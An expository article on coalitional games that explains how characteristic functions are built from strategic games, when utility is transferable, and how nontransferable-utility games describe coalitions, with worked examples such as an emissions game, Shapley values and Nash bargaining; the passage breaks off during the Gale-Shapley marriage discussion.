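# Transferable and Nontransferable Utility in Coalitional Games: How the Characteristic Function Is Defined and When Each Form Applies

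## What does a characteristic function describe?

A coalitional game is a mathematical model of what groups of decision-makers, called players, can achieve by acting together. The players may be people, firms, political parties or states. The central object of the game is the characteristic function, a rule that specifies what each possible group can obtain for its members. In the simplest version, the function gives each group one number, a total that the members may divide as they like. Economists use coalitional games to share the cost of a joint facility, and political scientists use them to measure the power of parties in a parliament.

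The model contains only results, not moves or strategies. The modeler must therefore calculate the numbers from a fuller description of the situation before applying the theory, and those numbers depend on the modeler's assumptions.

### Strategic games and binding agreements

The fuller description is usually a strategic game, which lists the set $N$ of players, each player's strategies, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A three-player example, the emissions game, is enough for most purposes.

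Each of three firms emits $e = 0$, $1$ or $2$ units of a pollutant. Emitting brings the firm a benefit $b(e)$, with $b(0)=0$, $b(1)=5$ and $b(2)=6$. Every unit that anyone emits costs every firm 3. The payoff of firm $i$ is therefore

$$u_i = b(e_i) - 3(e_1 + e_2 + e_3).$$

The costs simply add up, so one firm's choice has the same effect on everybody's payoff whatever the other two do:

| Units the firm emits | Its benefit | Cost to itself | Net effect on itself | Cost to the other two together | Net effect on all three |
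|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | −12 |

The fourth column shows that a firm's own payoff is 2 higher when it emits one unit than under either alternative, whatever the other firms do, so one unit is its dominant strategy. If all three firms follow it, they emit three units in total and each gets $5 - 9 = -4$. The last column shows that any emission lowers the firms' total payoff, so the total is highest when no firm emits and each gets 0.

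All three firms would gain from an agreement to emit nothing. But a firm that expects the other two to keep the agreement gets 2 by breaking it, and leaves each of them with −3. The prisoners' dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by giving evidence against the other, has the same structure. In *Lectures on Game Theory*, Aumann remarks that the outcome in which both stay silent may be good but is not self-enforcing. An agreement is self-enforcing only if no party gains by departing from it while the rest comply. When nothing else binds the parties, as with many international treaties, he expects them to break any agreement that is not self-enforcing.

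Coalitional theory instead studies what players would agree on when they can make binding agreements, which a court or some other outside power enforces. A coalition is any nonempty group $S$ of players who might make such an agreement. It can be a single player or the set $N$ of all players, called the grand coalition, so three players give seven possible coalitions. The players outside $S$, who form the set $N \setminus S$, are called outsiders.

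The members of a coalition can also agree to randomise. Suppose firms 1 and 2 want exactly one of them to emit a unit, and want each to be equally likely to do so. If each firm tosses its own coin to decide whether to emit, both emit a quarter of the time and neither emits a quarter of the time. If they toss a single coin, with heads for firm 1 and tails for firm 2, exactly one of them always emits. Such a joint random choice is called a correlated strategy. It is a probability distribution over the members' combinations of actions, so the payoffs are expected payoffs.

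### From strategies to a table of worths

Von Neumann and Morgenstern fully developed the characteristic function in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Von Neumann had published the first phases of the work in 1928. According to Kalai's *Games in Coalitional Form* (2007), the book introduced a strategic theory of games, which deals with how players select strategies, and a coalitional theory, which deals with how groups form and distribute payoff among their members.

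Von Neumann connected them with a result about two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin; player 1 wins a penny if the sides match and loses one if they differ. If player 1 settles on heads, an opponent who guesses this wins every time. If player 1 tosses the coin, the expected payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold player 1 to 0 by tossing too. Von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has an expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee and the opponent can hold player 1 to, provided the players may randomise. Neither side can expect to do better against a competent opponent, so this number is a reasonable summary of the game.

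The summary no longer works with three players, because their interests partly coincide and what a player can expect depends on whom that player joins. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore considered each coalition $S$ separately. They treated its members as a single player and all the outsiders as a single opponent, and recorded the number that this two-sided contest yields for $S$. That number is the coalition's worth, $v(S)$. In modern terms, it is the coalition's maximin guarantee, the most it can secure whatever the outsiders do.

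The Mathematical Association of America's contents list for the book places the definition in a chapter on zero-sum games, where all players' payoffs always sum to zero. Treating the coalition and the outsiders as two opposed camps is exactly right in these games, because the outsiders gain whatever the coalition loses. It is much less obviously right in the emissions game, where all three firms can lose at once.

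The emissions game has 27 combinations of strategies with three payoffs each, or 81 numbers, while the table of worths has only seven. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents the characteristic function as the last of several steps of abstraction. The most detailed description of a game is a tree that records who moves when and what each player knows at that moment. Dropping the timing and the information leaves the strategic game, and dropping the strategies leaves the characteristic function. He goes this far because predictions from the detailed descriptions can be highly sensitive to details that an analyst may not know or may not care about. The drawback is that a table of worths doesn't show the choices behind its entries.

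The details that a characteristic function leaves out sometimes don't matter. Kalai describes a parliament in which a bill needs 50 votes and three parties hold 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties together can pass a bill and no party can pass one alone, so the characteristic function gives 1 to every coalition of two or more parties and 0 to each party on its own. The 49-vote party therefore has the same position as the 12-vote party, even though its seat count makes it look stronger.

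In other games, the lost detail matters more. Nobody can tell from $v(S)$ what the members of $S$ had to do to secure that amount, or what the outsiders would have had to do, and perhaps sacrifice, to keep them from getting more. Two situations that differ in these respects can have the same characteristic function, and every solution computed from it will then be the same for both.

### Dividing the total

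When the members of a coalition can divide their total payoff in any way, a coalitional game is a pair $(N, v)$, where $N$ is the set of players and $v$ assigns each coalition its total, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ by convention. Most of the theory is about how the players should or will divide $v(N)$.

That question presupposes that it pays for everyone to cooperate. The usual condition is superadditivity:

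$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \cap T = \emptyset.$$

Two separate groups that merge can go on doing what they did before, so they should get at least as much together as apart. This argument is persuasive when neither group's payoff depends on what the other does, but weaker otherwise. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, define a game so that merging never lowers the groups' total, while Aumann's lectures assume this only where they state it. When this condition holds, no division of the players into separate groups produces more than $v(N)$.

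A payoff vector $x$ lists what each player receives. It is an imputation if

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad \text{and} \quad x_i \ge v(\{i\}) \ \text{ for every player } i.$$

In an imputation, the players divide everything available, and each gets at least what he or she could get alone. In the parliament, any three nonnegative shares that sum to 1 form an imputation, so the definition narrows the possible outcomes very little.

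The core applies to every coalition the test that an imputation applies to single players. It is the set of payoff vectors with

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

If some coalition received less than its worth, its members could leave, collect $v(S)$, and divide it so that each was better off. A payoff vector in the core gives no coalition a reason to leave. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881 and called it final settlements. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern already used the core but credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition.

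The core can be empty, as it is in the parliament example. However the prize is divided, some pair of parties receives at most two thirds of it in total, but that pair could take all of it by forming a coalition. Serrano interprets an empty core as a sign of strong instability.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always exists and always gives a single answer. With $n$ players and $|S|$ for the number of members of $S$, it pays player $i$

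$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr].$$

The Shapley value can be calculated by imagining that the players enter a room one by one in random order. Each player receives the amount by which their arrival raises the worth of the group already there, and their Shapley value is the average of that amount over all $n!$ orders. In the parliament, the party that arrives second always turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of $1/3$.

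Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of the following conditions. The rule must distribute exactly $v(N)$, pay equal amounts to players who contribute equally to every coalition, and pay nothing to a player who never adds anything. It must also be additive, meaning that if each coalition's worth in one game is the sum of its worths in two others, each player's payment is the sum of his or her payments in those two.

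Aumann's example of a market with one buyer and two sellers shows how far the core and the Shapley value can diverge. The buyer wants one unit, either seller can supply it, and the trade creates a gain of 1. So $v(S)=1$ if $S$ contains the buyer and at least one seller, and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. The core is a single point, where the buyer gets everything. If one seller received any positive amount, the buyer and the other seller would together get less than 1 and could do better by trading with each other. The Shapley value is $2/3$ for the buyer and $1/6$ for each seller, because the buyer's arrival makes a trade possible in four of the six orders in which the players can arrive, and each seller's arrival does so in one. Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation, though he admits that authors disagree about this classification.

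### Two choices that come first

Both formulas take $v$ as given, so whatever went into $v$ goes into the answer. Two choices matter most.

The form of a characteristic function depends partly on whether members of a coalition can move payoff among themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that they can. They took every participant's aim to be money, and money to be "freely transferable and identical, even in the quantitative sense" with the satisfaction each participant wants. Under transferable utility (TU), a coalition can divide its total payoff in any way without changing the total, so one number per coalition is enough. In the general case of nontransferable utility (NTU), the function instead assigns each coalition $S$ a set $V(S)$ of the payoff vectors it can reach. Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg introduced this generalisation in 1960.

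The grand coalition in the emissions game illustrates the difference. Its total payoff is highest when no firm emits, so $v(N) = 0$. If the firms can pay one another, they can divide that 0 in any way. For example, firms 2 and 3 might each pay firm 1 one unit of money, for payoffs of $(2, -1, -1)$. If they cannot, firm 1 can get a payoff of 2 only by emitting one unit while the others emit nothing, which gives payoffs of $(2, -3, -3)$.

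The other choice concerns the outsiders. Serrano points out that the standard model implicitly assumes that outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from reaching the payoffs in its set. This assumption is harmless in some applications. Kalai gives the example of three municipalities that need water purification plants. Two of them would pay 20 and 30 million dollars for separate plants but 40 million for a joint one, so their coalition is worth the 10 million they save, regardless of what the third town builds.

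In the emissions game, a coalition's payoff depends on what outsiders do. A single firm faces two outsiders, who together can emit zero to four units, so its payoff can vary by 12. A pair of firms faces one outsider, which can emit up to two units. Each unit the outsider emits lowers the pair's joint payoff by 6, so that payoff can also vary by 12. An outsider would emit two units if it wanted to harm the coalition, one if it cared only about its own payoff, and none if it exercised restraint. The rules of the game do not determine which of these to assume, so the analyst must choose before filling in the table's entries for the six smaller coalitions. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so its entry does not depend on this choice.

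## When can utility be transferred?

Nobody can hand satisfaction over to somebody else. People can hand over money, and under two conditions a payment of money changes the players' payoffs just as a transfer of utility would. Kaneko and Wooders treat these conditions separately, because one is a rule of the game and the other is a fact about preferences. The rule is that players may make side payments, which are transfers of money on top of whatever else they agree. The fact about preferences is that each player's utility is linear in money. If $x$ is the outcome of the game and $m$ is the money that player $i$ receives (or pays, if $m$ is negative), utility has the form

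$$U_i(x, m) = u_i(x) + m.$$

Economists call this quasi-linear utility. When one player gives another a dollar, the giver's utility falls by 1 and the recipient's rises by 1, so the total stays the same. A coalition can divide its total in any way only if both conditions hold.

Either condition can hold without the other. Companies that care only about profit value every dollar alike, but competition law may forbid them to pay one another. Two friends can pay each other, but a dollar may matter far more to the one who has less.

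The emissions game has no money in it, so a modeler who wants to use transferable utility has to add some. Kaneko and Wooders do this for any strategic game by replacing $u_i(x)$ with the game's payoff. A firm's full utility is then its payoff in the game plus $m$. This treats the benefits and costs of emissions as sums of money and assumes firms can use money to buy things outside the game.

### Four conditions on preferences

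Kaneko and Wooders derive the quasi-linear form from four conditions on how a player ranks pairs $(x, m)$ of an outcome and a sum of money:

1. The player can compare any two pairs, and the comparisons are consistent: if one pair is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
2. For a given outcome, more money is always better.
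3. Some amount of money can make up for any change of outcome.
4. If the player is indifferent between $(x, m)$ and $(y, m')$, the player remains indifferent after the same sum is added to both.

The proof constructs $u$ by taking any outcome $x_0$ as a benchmark. For each outcome $x$, $u(x)$ is the sum of money that makes $(x_0, u(x))$ exactly as good as $(x, 0)$. This sum exists by condition 3 and is unique by condition 2. By condition 4, adding $m$ to both sides preserves the indifference, so $(x, m)$ is exactly as good as $(x_0, u(x)+m)$. Any two pairs can therefore be compared by the money that accompanies the benchmark, and by condition 2 the player prefers the pair with the larger $u(x)+m$.

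The number $u(x)$ is what the player would pay to have $x$ instead of the benchmark. Condition 4 means that this amount doesn't depend on how much money the player already has, which economists describe as having no income effects.

In the following example, what a painting is worth to two people, and which of them should have it, depends on who has the money. Suppose that Ann and Ben each get utility equal to the square root of their money, plus 2 if they own the painting. With 100 dollars and no painting, Ann would pay up to 36 dollars for it, because $\sqrt{64}+2=\sqrt{100}$. With 25 dollars, she would pay only up to 16, because $\sqrt{9}+2=\sqrt{25}$. Now let Ann have 100 dollars while Ben has 25 dollars and the painting. Ben would sell for 24 dollars or more, so they can agree on a price between 24 and 36 dollars, and the painting goes to Ann. If instead Ben has the 100 dollars and Ann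 has the 25 dollars and the painting, it goes to Ben.

With quasi-linear utility, this can't happen. An agreement is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If the painting is worth 36 dollars to Ann and 16 to Ben however much money they have, every efficient agreement gives it to Ann. The painting then adds 36 to the pair's total, whatever Ann pays Ben. Kaneko and Wooders also describe a weaker version of condition 4 under which richer players are willing to pay more. Such preferences generally require the NTU form.

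### When money moves but utility does not

Now suppose there is no painting, and Ann and Ben share 100 dollars, which they may divide however they like. Each has utility equal to the square root of the money he or she ends up with.

| Ann's dollars | Ben's dollars | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 64 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

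Ann and Ben can divide the money freely, but the sum of their utilities depends on the division, so no single number describes what the pair can achieve. If the worth of the pair were 14.14, Ann could have a utility of 10 and Ben 4.14, but Ann reaches 10 only when she has all the money, which leaves Ben with 0. If the worth were 10, the first two rows would be impossible. The best available combinations of utilities $a$ and $b$ lie on the quarter circle $a^2+b^2=100$, whereas transferable utility requires a straight line.

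If Ann and Ben prefer more money to less and choose only between sums they are sure to get, they make the same choices whether we record utility as $\sqrt{m}$ or as $m$. All four conditions hold, and we could square both scales and say that the pair is worth 100. Gugl and Leroux call an economy "Almost TU" when efficiency doesn't depend on distribution but the agents' particular utility scales still rule out transferable utility.

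The square root matters once there are lotteries. Suppose Ann ranks lotteries by their expected utility and can take a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. Its expected utility is $\tfrac12\cdot 10 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 5$, which is the utility of 25 dollars for certain. The squared scale would rate the toss at 50, the same as 50 dollars for certain, but Ann would prefer the 50 dollars. A coalition that plays a correlated strategy faces such lotteries, so the four conditions are not enough for games in which players randomise.

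Kaneko and Wooders therefore add the standard axioms of expected utility and one further condition, risk neutrality. For any given outcome, a player must be indifferent between an even chance of two sums of money and their average for certain. The four conditions and the expected-utility axioms together imply that utility is $\varphi(u(x)+m)$, where $\varphi$ is an increasing function that describes the player's attitude to risk. In Ann's case $\varphi$ is the square root. Risk neutrality requires

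$$\tfrac12\varphi(a)+\tfrac12\varphi(b)=\varphi\!\left(\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b\right)$$

for all $a$ and $b$, and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines. After a change of units, utility is again $u(x)+m$, and this time the formula is valid for lotteries too.

Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, separates the same two assumptions. One is that the rate at which a person would exchange money for other goods doesn't depend on how much money the person has. The other, which is much stronger, is that every extra dollar adds the same utility. Shubik thinks the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had already shown that the stronger assumption is unreasonable over a large range of money. In Bernoulli's game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2^n$ dollars if the first heads comes on toss $n$. Each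 possible $n$ adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, but most people would pay very little to play.

With two players, some other curved utilities do keep the total constant. Let Ann's utility from having $m$ dollars be $\sqrt{m}$, as before, and let Ben's be $10-\sqrt{100-m}$, so that each extra dollar is worth more to him the more he has. However they split the 100 dollars, their utilities sum to 10. This fails with a third player because Ann and Ben's joint share can then vary. A dollar that Ben gives Ann must therefore add to her utility what it takes from his at every combination of their holdings, which is possible only if a dollar is always worth the same to both. Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved generally that in games with at least three players, utility is transferable without restriction exactly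 when each player's utility is linear in money. He also showed that this equivalence fails for two players.

### Small payments and single prizes

Hardly anyone has utility that is linear in money across all levels of wealth. Those who assume linearity usually defend it as a good approximation when side payments are small relative to the players' wealth.

This holds for Ann and Ben. If each already has 10,000 dollars before they share the 100 dollars, an even split raises the sum of their utilities by 0.4994, and giving everything to one of them raises it by 0.4988, a difference of about 0.1 percent. When they had nothing else, the sum was 14.14 with an even split and 10 when one of them got everything.

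Wealth also ensures that players can make the payments. The formula $u_i(x)+m$ puts no lower limit on $m$, so players can never run out of money. Kaneko and Wooders argue that this is harmless when incomes are large relative to the stakes of the game, since no player will accept a payoff below what they could get alone. They are less comfortable with large games whose solution depends on large coalitions, because the solution may require payments that some players can't afford. The characteristic function doesn't record players' budgets, so it can't show when this happens.

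They defend risk neutrality in a similar way. If a game is one of many a player faces over the years, and the player can borrow and save, gains and losses will largely average out. The player can then keep spending steady and need only care about the average payoff. This is plausible for a firm that bids for dozens of small contracts, but much less so for a family selling its only house.

Private information can keep utility from being fully transferable, even when players' preferences would allow it and side payments are available. *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments* (Salamanca, 2018) considers games in which players have private information and an agreement must give them a reason to be truthful. This requirement limits the payments they can promise one another.

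Utility can also be transferable without money. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, suggest a game with a single prize that everyone wants, in which a player's payoff is the probability of winning it. If a coalition's members have a combined 60 percent chance of winning, they can agree on a lottery that divides those 60 percentage points among them in any proportions. Players don't have to be risk neutral about money, because each has only two possible outcomes, winning and not winning, which makes expected utility linear in the probability of winning. The model assumes that players care only about whether they get the prize, and no player's chance can fall below zero.

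An example from Shubik shows how utility is lost when people use lotteries because money is not available. Two people inherit a painting that they can neither sell nor usefully cut in half. It is worth 100 to the first and 80 to the second. Tossing a coin for it gives them expected utilities of 50 and 40, and a lottery that gives the first person a 4/9 chance and the second a 5/9 chance gives each about 44. If both had enough money and valued it linearly, the first person could keep the painting and pay the second 50, leaving both with 50.

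### Markets and households

Most goods are not money, and people's willingness to pay for them usually depends on their income. This is one reason why economists have been warier of transferable utility than game theorists. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found out exactly when the assumption is legitimate for an exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own. The answer concerns indirect utility, which is the highest utility a consumer can reach at given prices $p$ with a given income $m$. Subject to some regularity conditions, the market has transferable utility if and only if each consumer's indirect utility can take the form

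$$w_i(p, m) = \alpha(p)\,m + \beta_i(p),$$

which economists call the Gorman polar form. The function $\beta_i$ may differ from person to person, so tastes can differ to some extent. But $\alpha$ has no subscript. At given prices, an extra dollar must add the same utility for everyone, rich or poor. The "only if" part is local: as Bergstrom and Varian prove it, transferable utility near an efficient allocation implies this form near the prices that support the allocation.

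Utility can be transferable without money as a separate good. Suppose two people have the same utility $\sqrt{xy}$ from $x$ loaves and $y$ bottles, and there are 16 loaves and 4 bottles. Every efficient division gives each person the same fraction of the loaves as of the bottles. If one person gets a quarter of everything, the utilities are $\sqrt{4\cdot 1}=2$ and $\sqrt{12\cdot 3}=6$. If they share equally, each has $\sqrt{8\cdot 2}=4$. The total is always 8, and a basket with four loaves to every bottle serves as the currency. Shubik mentions similar tastes of this kind as one reason transferable utility might be a tolerable approximation for a whole economy.

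In *Transferable utility and demand functions*, Chiappori and Gugl (2020) extend the result to groups that also share some goods, such as a couple who share a house. They fix the shared goods $g$ and consider the utility each person can get by spending a sum $r$ on private goods. Utility is transferable if and only if this utility can be written as $\alpha(g,p)\,r+\beta_i(g,p)$, again with the same $\alpha$ for everyone. Without shared goods, the condition reduces to Bergstrom and Varian's.

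The condition restricts what people buy, which can be observed even though utility cannot. With the shared goods and prices held fixed, each person's demand for each private good must be a straight-line function of their private spending, with the same slope for every member of the group. If the husband would spend 30 cents of an extra dollar on food, so must the wife, however much either already spends. Chiappori and Gugl propose to test this with household data by estimating each person's demand, checking that it is a straight line, and comparing the slopes. In their view, the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much the members of a group can differ.

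For Chiappori and Gugl, utility is transferable only if one pair of utility scales makes a couple's best combinations of utilities lie on a straight line with slope −1 at all prices and incomes. They also found that some couples with different tastes don't meet this condition, even though they would buy the same amount of the shared good under every efficient agreement. Suitable scales produce the straight line at any given prices, but the scales that work at one set of prices fail at another. This matters to a modeler who wants to know how a price change or a tax will affect the couple, but not to one who studies a single bargain at fixed prices.

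### Does transferable utility compare people?

The most common philosophical objection is that adding up different people's utilities makes no sense. Narens and Luce (1983) report that many economic theorists have thought it impossible to compare utilities between people, and quote the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the feelings in one mind with those in another. In *Value Equivalence Theorems*, Hart (1994) applies this objection to game theory, calling the TU form inappropriate for economies because it "implies the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility".

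Shubik's paper contains an example that seems to support the objection. Two people share a total of two units of each of two goods. The first person has utility $x_1^2+2x_2$ and the second has utility $x_1^4+3x_2$. The sum of these utilities is largest when the second person gets everything. Multiplying the first person's utility by 100 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the sum is then largest when the first person gets everything. Shubik concludes that the joint maximum has no meaning unless we can compare the two people's utilities.

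He nevertheless insists that transferability requires no such comparison, and the same example shows how both statements can be true. Each person values good 2 linearly, so it can serve as money. Dividing the first person's utility by 2 and the second's by 3 expresses both in units of good 2. The two units of good 1 are worth 2 units of good 2 to the first person and $16/3$ to the second. If both have enough of good 2 to pay each other, every efficient agreement gives all of good 1 to the second person. Multiplying someone's utility by 100 makes no difference, because converting it back into units of good 2 cancels the 100.

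Kaneko and Wooders give the general version of this reply. The number $v(S)$ is a sum of amounts that people would pay, and it is used to identify which agreements are efficient. If the members' total is below $v(S)$, they can switch to an outcome that reaches it and share the difference in money, so that everyone gains. If their total equals $v(S)$, nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Both statements depend on each person's own preferences, not on whether a dollar brings Ann more happiness than it brings Ben. The same is true of the core, which depends only on whether the members of some coalition could all do better by their own preferences.

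This reply seems right as far as the characteristic function goes, but it also means that we can infer less about welfare from $v(S)$ than people sometimes suppose. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post on bargaining, claims that payments make people's valuations comparable. In its example, Alice could exchange a pile of tokens for one dollar and Bob could exchange it for a billion. Since Bob can buy the tokens at a price that Alice is glad to accept, the post concludes that he values them more. One reader objected that utility is private and can't be compared. The trade shows that Bob would pay more dollars, which is all that efficiency requires, but not that he would get more satisfaction, because a rich person with a mild wish for something can outbid a poor person who desperately needs it.

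Comparing players' utilities becomes harder to avoid when a theory recommends one division as fair. If a rich player and a poor player can earn 10 dollars together and nothing apart, the Shapley value gives them 5 dollars each. That treats them equally in dollars but may not benefit them equally. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Shapley, who invented the value, accepts that comparisons enter at this point. He calls an outcome acceptable as the value of a game only if the players' utilities can be rescaled so that the outcome is both efficient and equitable. The scaling factors contain an implicit comparison, which Shapley treats as derived from the solution rather than as a foundation for the theory. Under transferable utility, money fixes those factors in advance, and a dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

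## How is a coalition described when utility cannot be transferred?

Without transferable utility, the characteristic function gives each coalition $S$ a set $V(S)$ of payoff vectors instead of a number. Take firms 1 and 2 in the emissions game, and suppose that firm 3 emits nothing. The pair can choose among nine combinations of emissions, with these payoffs for firm 1 and firm 2:

| | Firm 2 emits 0 | Firm 2 emits 1 | Firm 2 emits 2 |
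|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 emits 0 | (0, 0) | (−3, 2) | (−6, 0) |
| Firm 1 emits 1 | (2, −3) | (−1, −1) | (−4, −3) |
| Firm 1 emits 2 | (0, −6) | (−3, −4) | (−6, −6) |

Six of these outcomes are worse than (0, 0) for at least one firm and better for neither. The other three are (0, 0), (2, −3) and (−3, 2). The firms can also randomise. If they toss a coin, and firm 1 emits one unit on heads and neither firm emits on tails, their expected payoffs are (1, −1.5). With other odds they can reach any point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, −3) and, in the same way, any point on the line from (0, 0) to (−3, 2).

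On a graph with firm 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and firm 2's on the vertical axis, the boundary of what the pair can reach falls gently from (−3, 2) to the origin, then more steeply to (2, −3). To the right of the origin, firm 2 loses 1.5 units for every unit that firm 1 gains.

If the firms can pay each other, they will emit nothing and divide the total of 0 in any way they like. The boundary is then a straight line through the origin with slope −1, which includes the point (1, −1). Without payments, the firms cannot achieve (1, −1), because firm 2 gets at most −1.5 when firm 1 gets 1. The two boundaries meet only at the origin. The boundary without payments is bent, so a single number cannot describe it, as with Ann and Ben's quarter circle.

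### The set V(S) and its properties

Each vector in $V(S)$ lists one payoff for every member of $S$. For the two firms, with firm 3 emitting nothing, the set is

$$V(\{1,2\}) = \{(x_1,x_2) : x_1 \le 2,\; x_2 \le 2,\; 3x_1+2x_2 \le 0,\; 2x_1+3x_2 \le 0\}.$$

Neither firm can get more than 2, and the last two inequalities describe the two sloping parts of the boundary.

Aumann arrived at sets of this kind by asking when a coalition can credibly reject one payoff vector in favour of another. All its members must prefer the new vector, and together they must be able to get at least the payoffs it gives them. He calls a coalition "effective" for a vector if it meets the second condition. With transferable utility, $S$ is effective for $x$ exactly when its members' payoffs in $x$ add up to no more than $v(S)$. Without transferable utility, no such simple test exists, so Aumann had the characteristic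 function assign to each coalition the set of vectors for which it is effective, and he required these sets to have several properties.

If a vector is in $V(S)$, so is every vector that gives each member the same or less. The emissions pair's set therefore contains (−10, −10), although neither firm can lose more than 6 when firm 3 emits nothing. This makes sense if a vector belongs to $V(S)$ when the coalition can get its members *at least* those payoffs. Aumann records separately which vectors all the players together can produce exactly. Including the extra vectors does no harm, since nobody would choose them, and it lets the modeler describe a set by its upper boundary alone.

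$V(S)$ must also be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Convexity is justified if the coalition can use correlated strategies and the payoffs are expected utilities. If the two firms could not randomise, only (2, −3) would give firm 1 a payoff of at least 1, and firm 2 would get −3 instead of −1.5.

Kaneko and Wooders do not require convexity, and one of their examples, a majority vote, would violate it. A coalition with more than half of the votes can choose any alternative, while a smaller one can guarantee each member only the payoff from his or her worst alternative. Each alternative adds one point to a majority's set, together with everything below that point, but nothing between the points for different alternatives.

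Aumann also requires $V(S)$ to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. If two people could reach every total below 10 but not 10 itself, they could improve on any agreement they made. Kaneko and Wooders add the requirement that payoffs be bounded among the vectors in $V(S)$ that give every member at least what that member could get alone.

The last property is superadditivity, which Aumann states without adding up any payoffs. In the notation used here,

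$$V(S) \times V(T) \subseteq V(S \cup T) \quad \text{whenever } S \cap T = \emptyset.$$

If $S$ and $T$ can each get certain payoffs for their own members, then together they can get those payoffs for all members of both. Aumann showed that this holds for both of his methods of deriving $V$ from a strategic game, alpha and beta, which differ in whether the coalition or the outsiders commit first.

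### Transferable utility as a special case

A TU game can be written in the same form:

$$V(S) = \Bigl\{x : \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le v(S)\Bigr\}.$$

This set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For two players the boundary is a line with slope −1, and for three players it is a plane. The set is closed and convex, and it contains every payoff vector worse than one of its members. Superadditivity of the sets becomes the condition $v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T)$, because $S$ can reach any vector that adds up to $v(S)$ and $T$ any vector that adds up to $v(T)$.

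The NTU form is the general one. Its name is misleading because the theory only avoids assuming that utility is transferable; it does not require that utility cannot be transferred. Kaneko and Wooders similarly call the older name, "game without side payments", slightly misleading because such a game may allow side payments. Kalai counts TU games among the NTU games, but many economists who study marriage and labour markets use NTU only for games without transferable utility. Kalai's usage has the advantage that a theorem about all NTU games also covers TU games.

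Kaneko and Wooders describe the NTU form as a heavy mathematical tool, good for proving general theorems but often less convenient than working directly with the situation being studied. With three players, a TU game is a list of seven numbers, whereas an NTU game is a list of seven regions in up to three dimensions.

The theory does not require payoff numbers. The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* define $V(S)$ as the set of outcomes that $S$ can bring about, and give each player only a ranking of outcomes. In the notes, a TU game is the special case in which outcomes are divisions of money and each player prefers divisions that give him or her more.

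### From bargaining to the general form

In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, a memoir of his student years, Shubik (1992) judges that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed transferable utility because it greatly simplified their theory, though logic did not require it. Economists objected that the characteristic function relied on a magic "utility pill", a substance of which every extra unit was worth the same to every trader. Shubik recalls that the prevailing view among economists in the 1950s was that this made cooperative game theory virtually useless for economics.

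In a 1953 abstract, Shapley and Shubik pointed out that the theory didn't need to assume transferable utility, and that cooperative solutions could be defined for players who only rank outcomes. A full development took several more years. Aumann and Peleg cited the abstract when they introduced the general form in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (1960), and Aumann's paper on the core followed a year later.

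*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) had earlier treated the two-person case. It represents two bargainers by the set of utility pairs they can reach through agreement, with (0, 0) for no agreement. Nash assumes the set is convex, because the bargainers can use lotteries, and that it is bounded and includes its boundary. Neither bargainer can affect the other without consent, so the question of hostile outsiders does not arise.

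In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter objects and have no money. Bill owns five objects and Jack owns four. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill but 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Most of the possible gains come from giving Jack's things to Bill, who owns little that Jack wants in return. By exchanging objects, Bill can gain 12 and Jack 5, or Bill 6 and Jack 7. An even lottery between these two bargains gives expected gains of 9 for Bill and 6 for Jack, which is the most Jack can expect if Bill's expected gain is 9.

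Money changes this if Bill and Jack value it linearly over the sums involved. They can then give each object to the person who values it more, for a total gain of 18, and divide that gain with a payment. Nash's solution, the point where the product of the two gains is largest, moves from (12, 5) to (9, 9).

### Marriages with and without money

With more players, whether utility is transferable also affects which partnerships last. Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, consider equal numbers of men and women, each of whom ranks the members of the other sex. A set of marriages is unstable if some man and woman prefer each other to their own spouses. Nobody can pay anybody else, so stability depends only on the rankings.

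Gale and Shapley proved that a stable set of marriages always exists by showing how to find one. Every man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman keeps her best proposal on hold and rejects the rest, and the rejected men propose to their next choices. This continues until every woman has a proposal. If a man then prefers some other woman to his wife, he has already proposed to her, and she turned him down for someone she liked better, so she does not want to leave with him.

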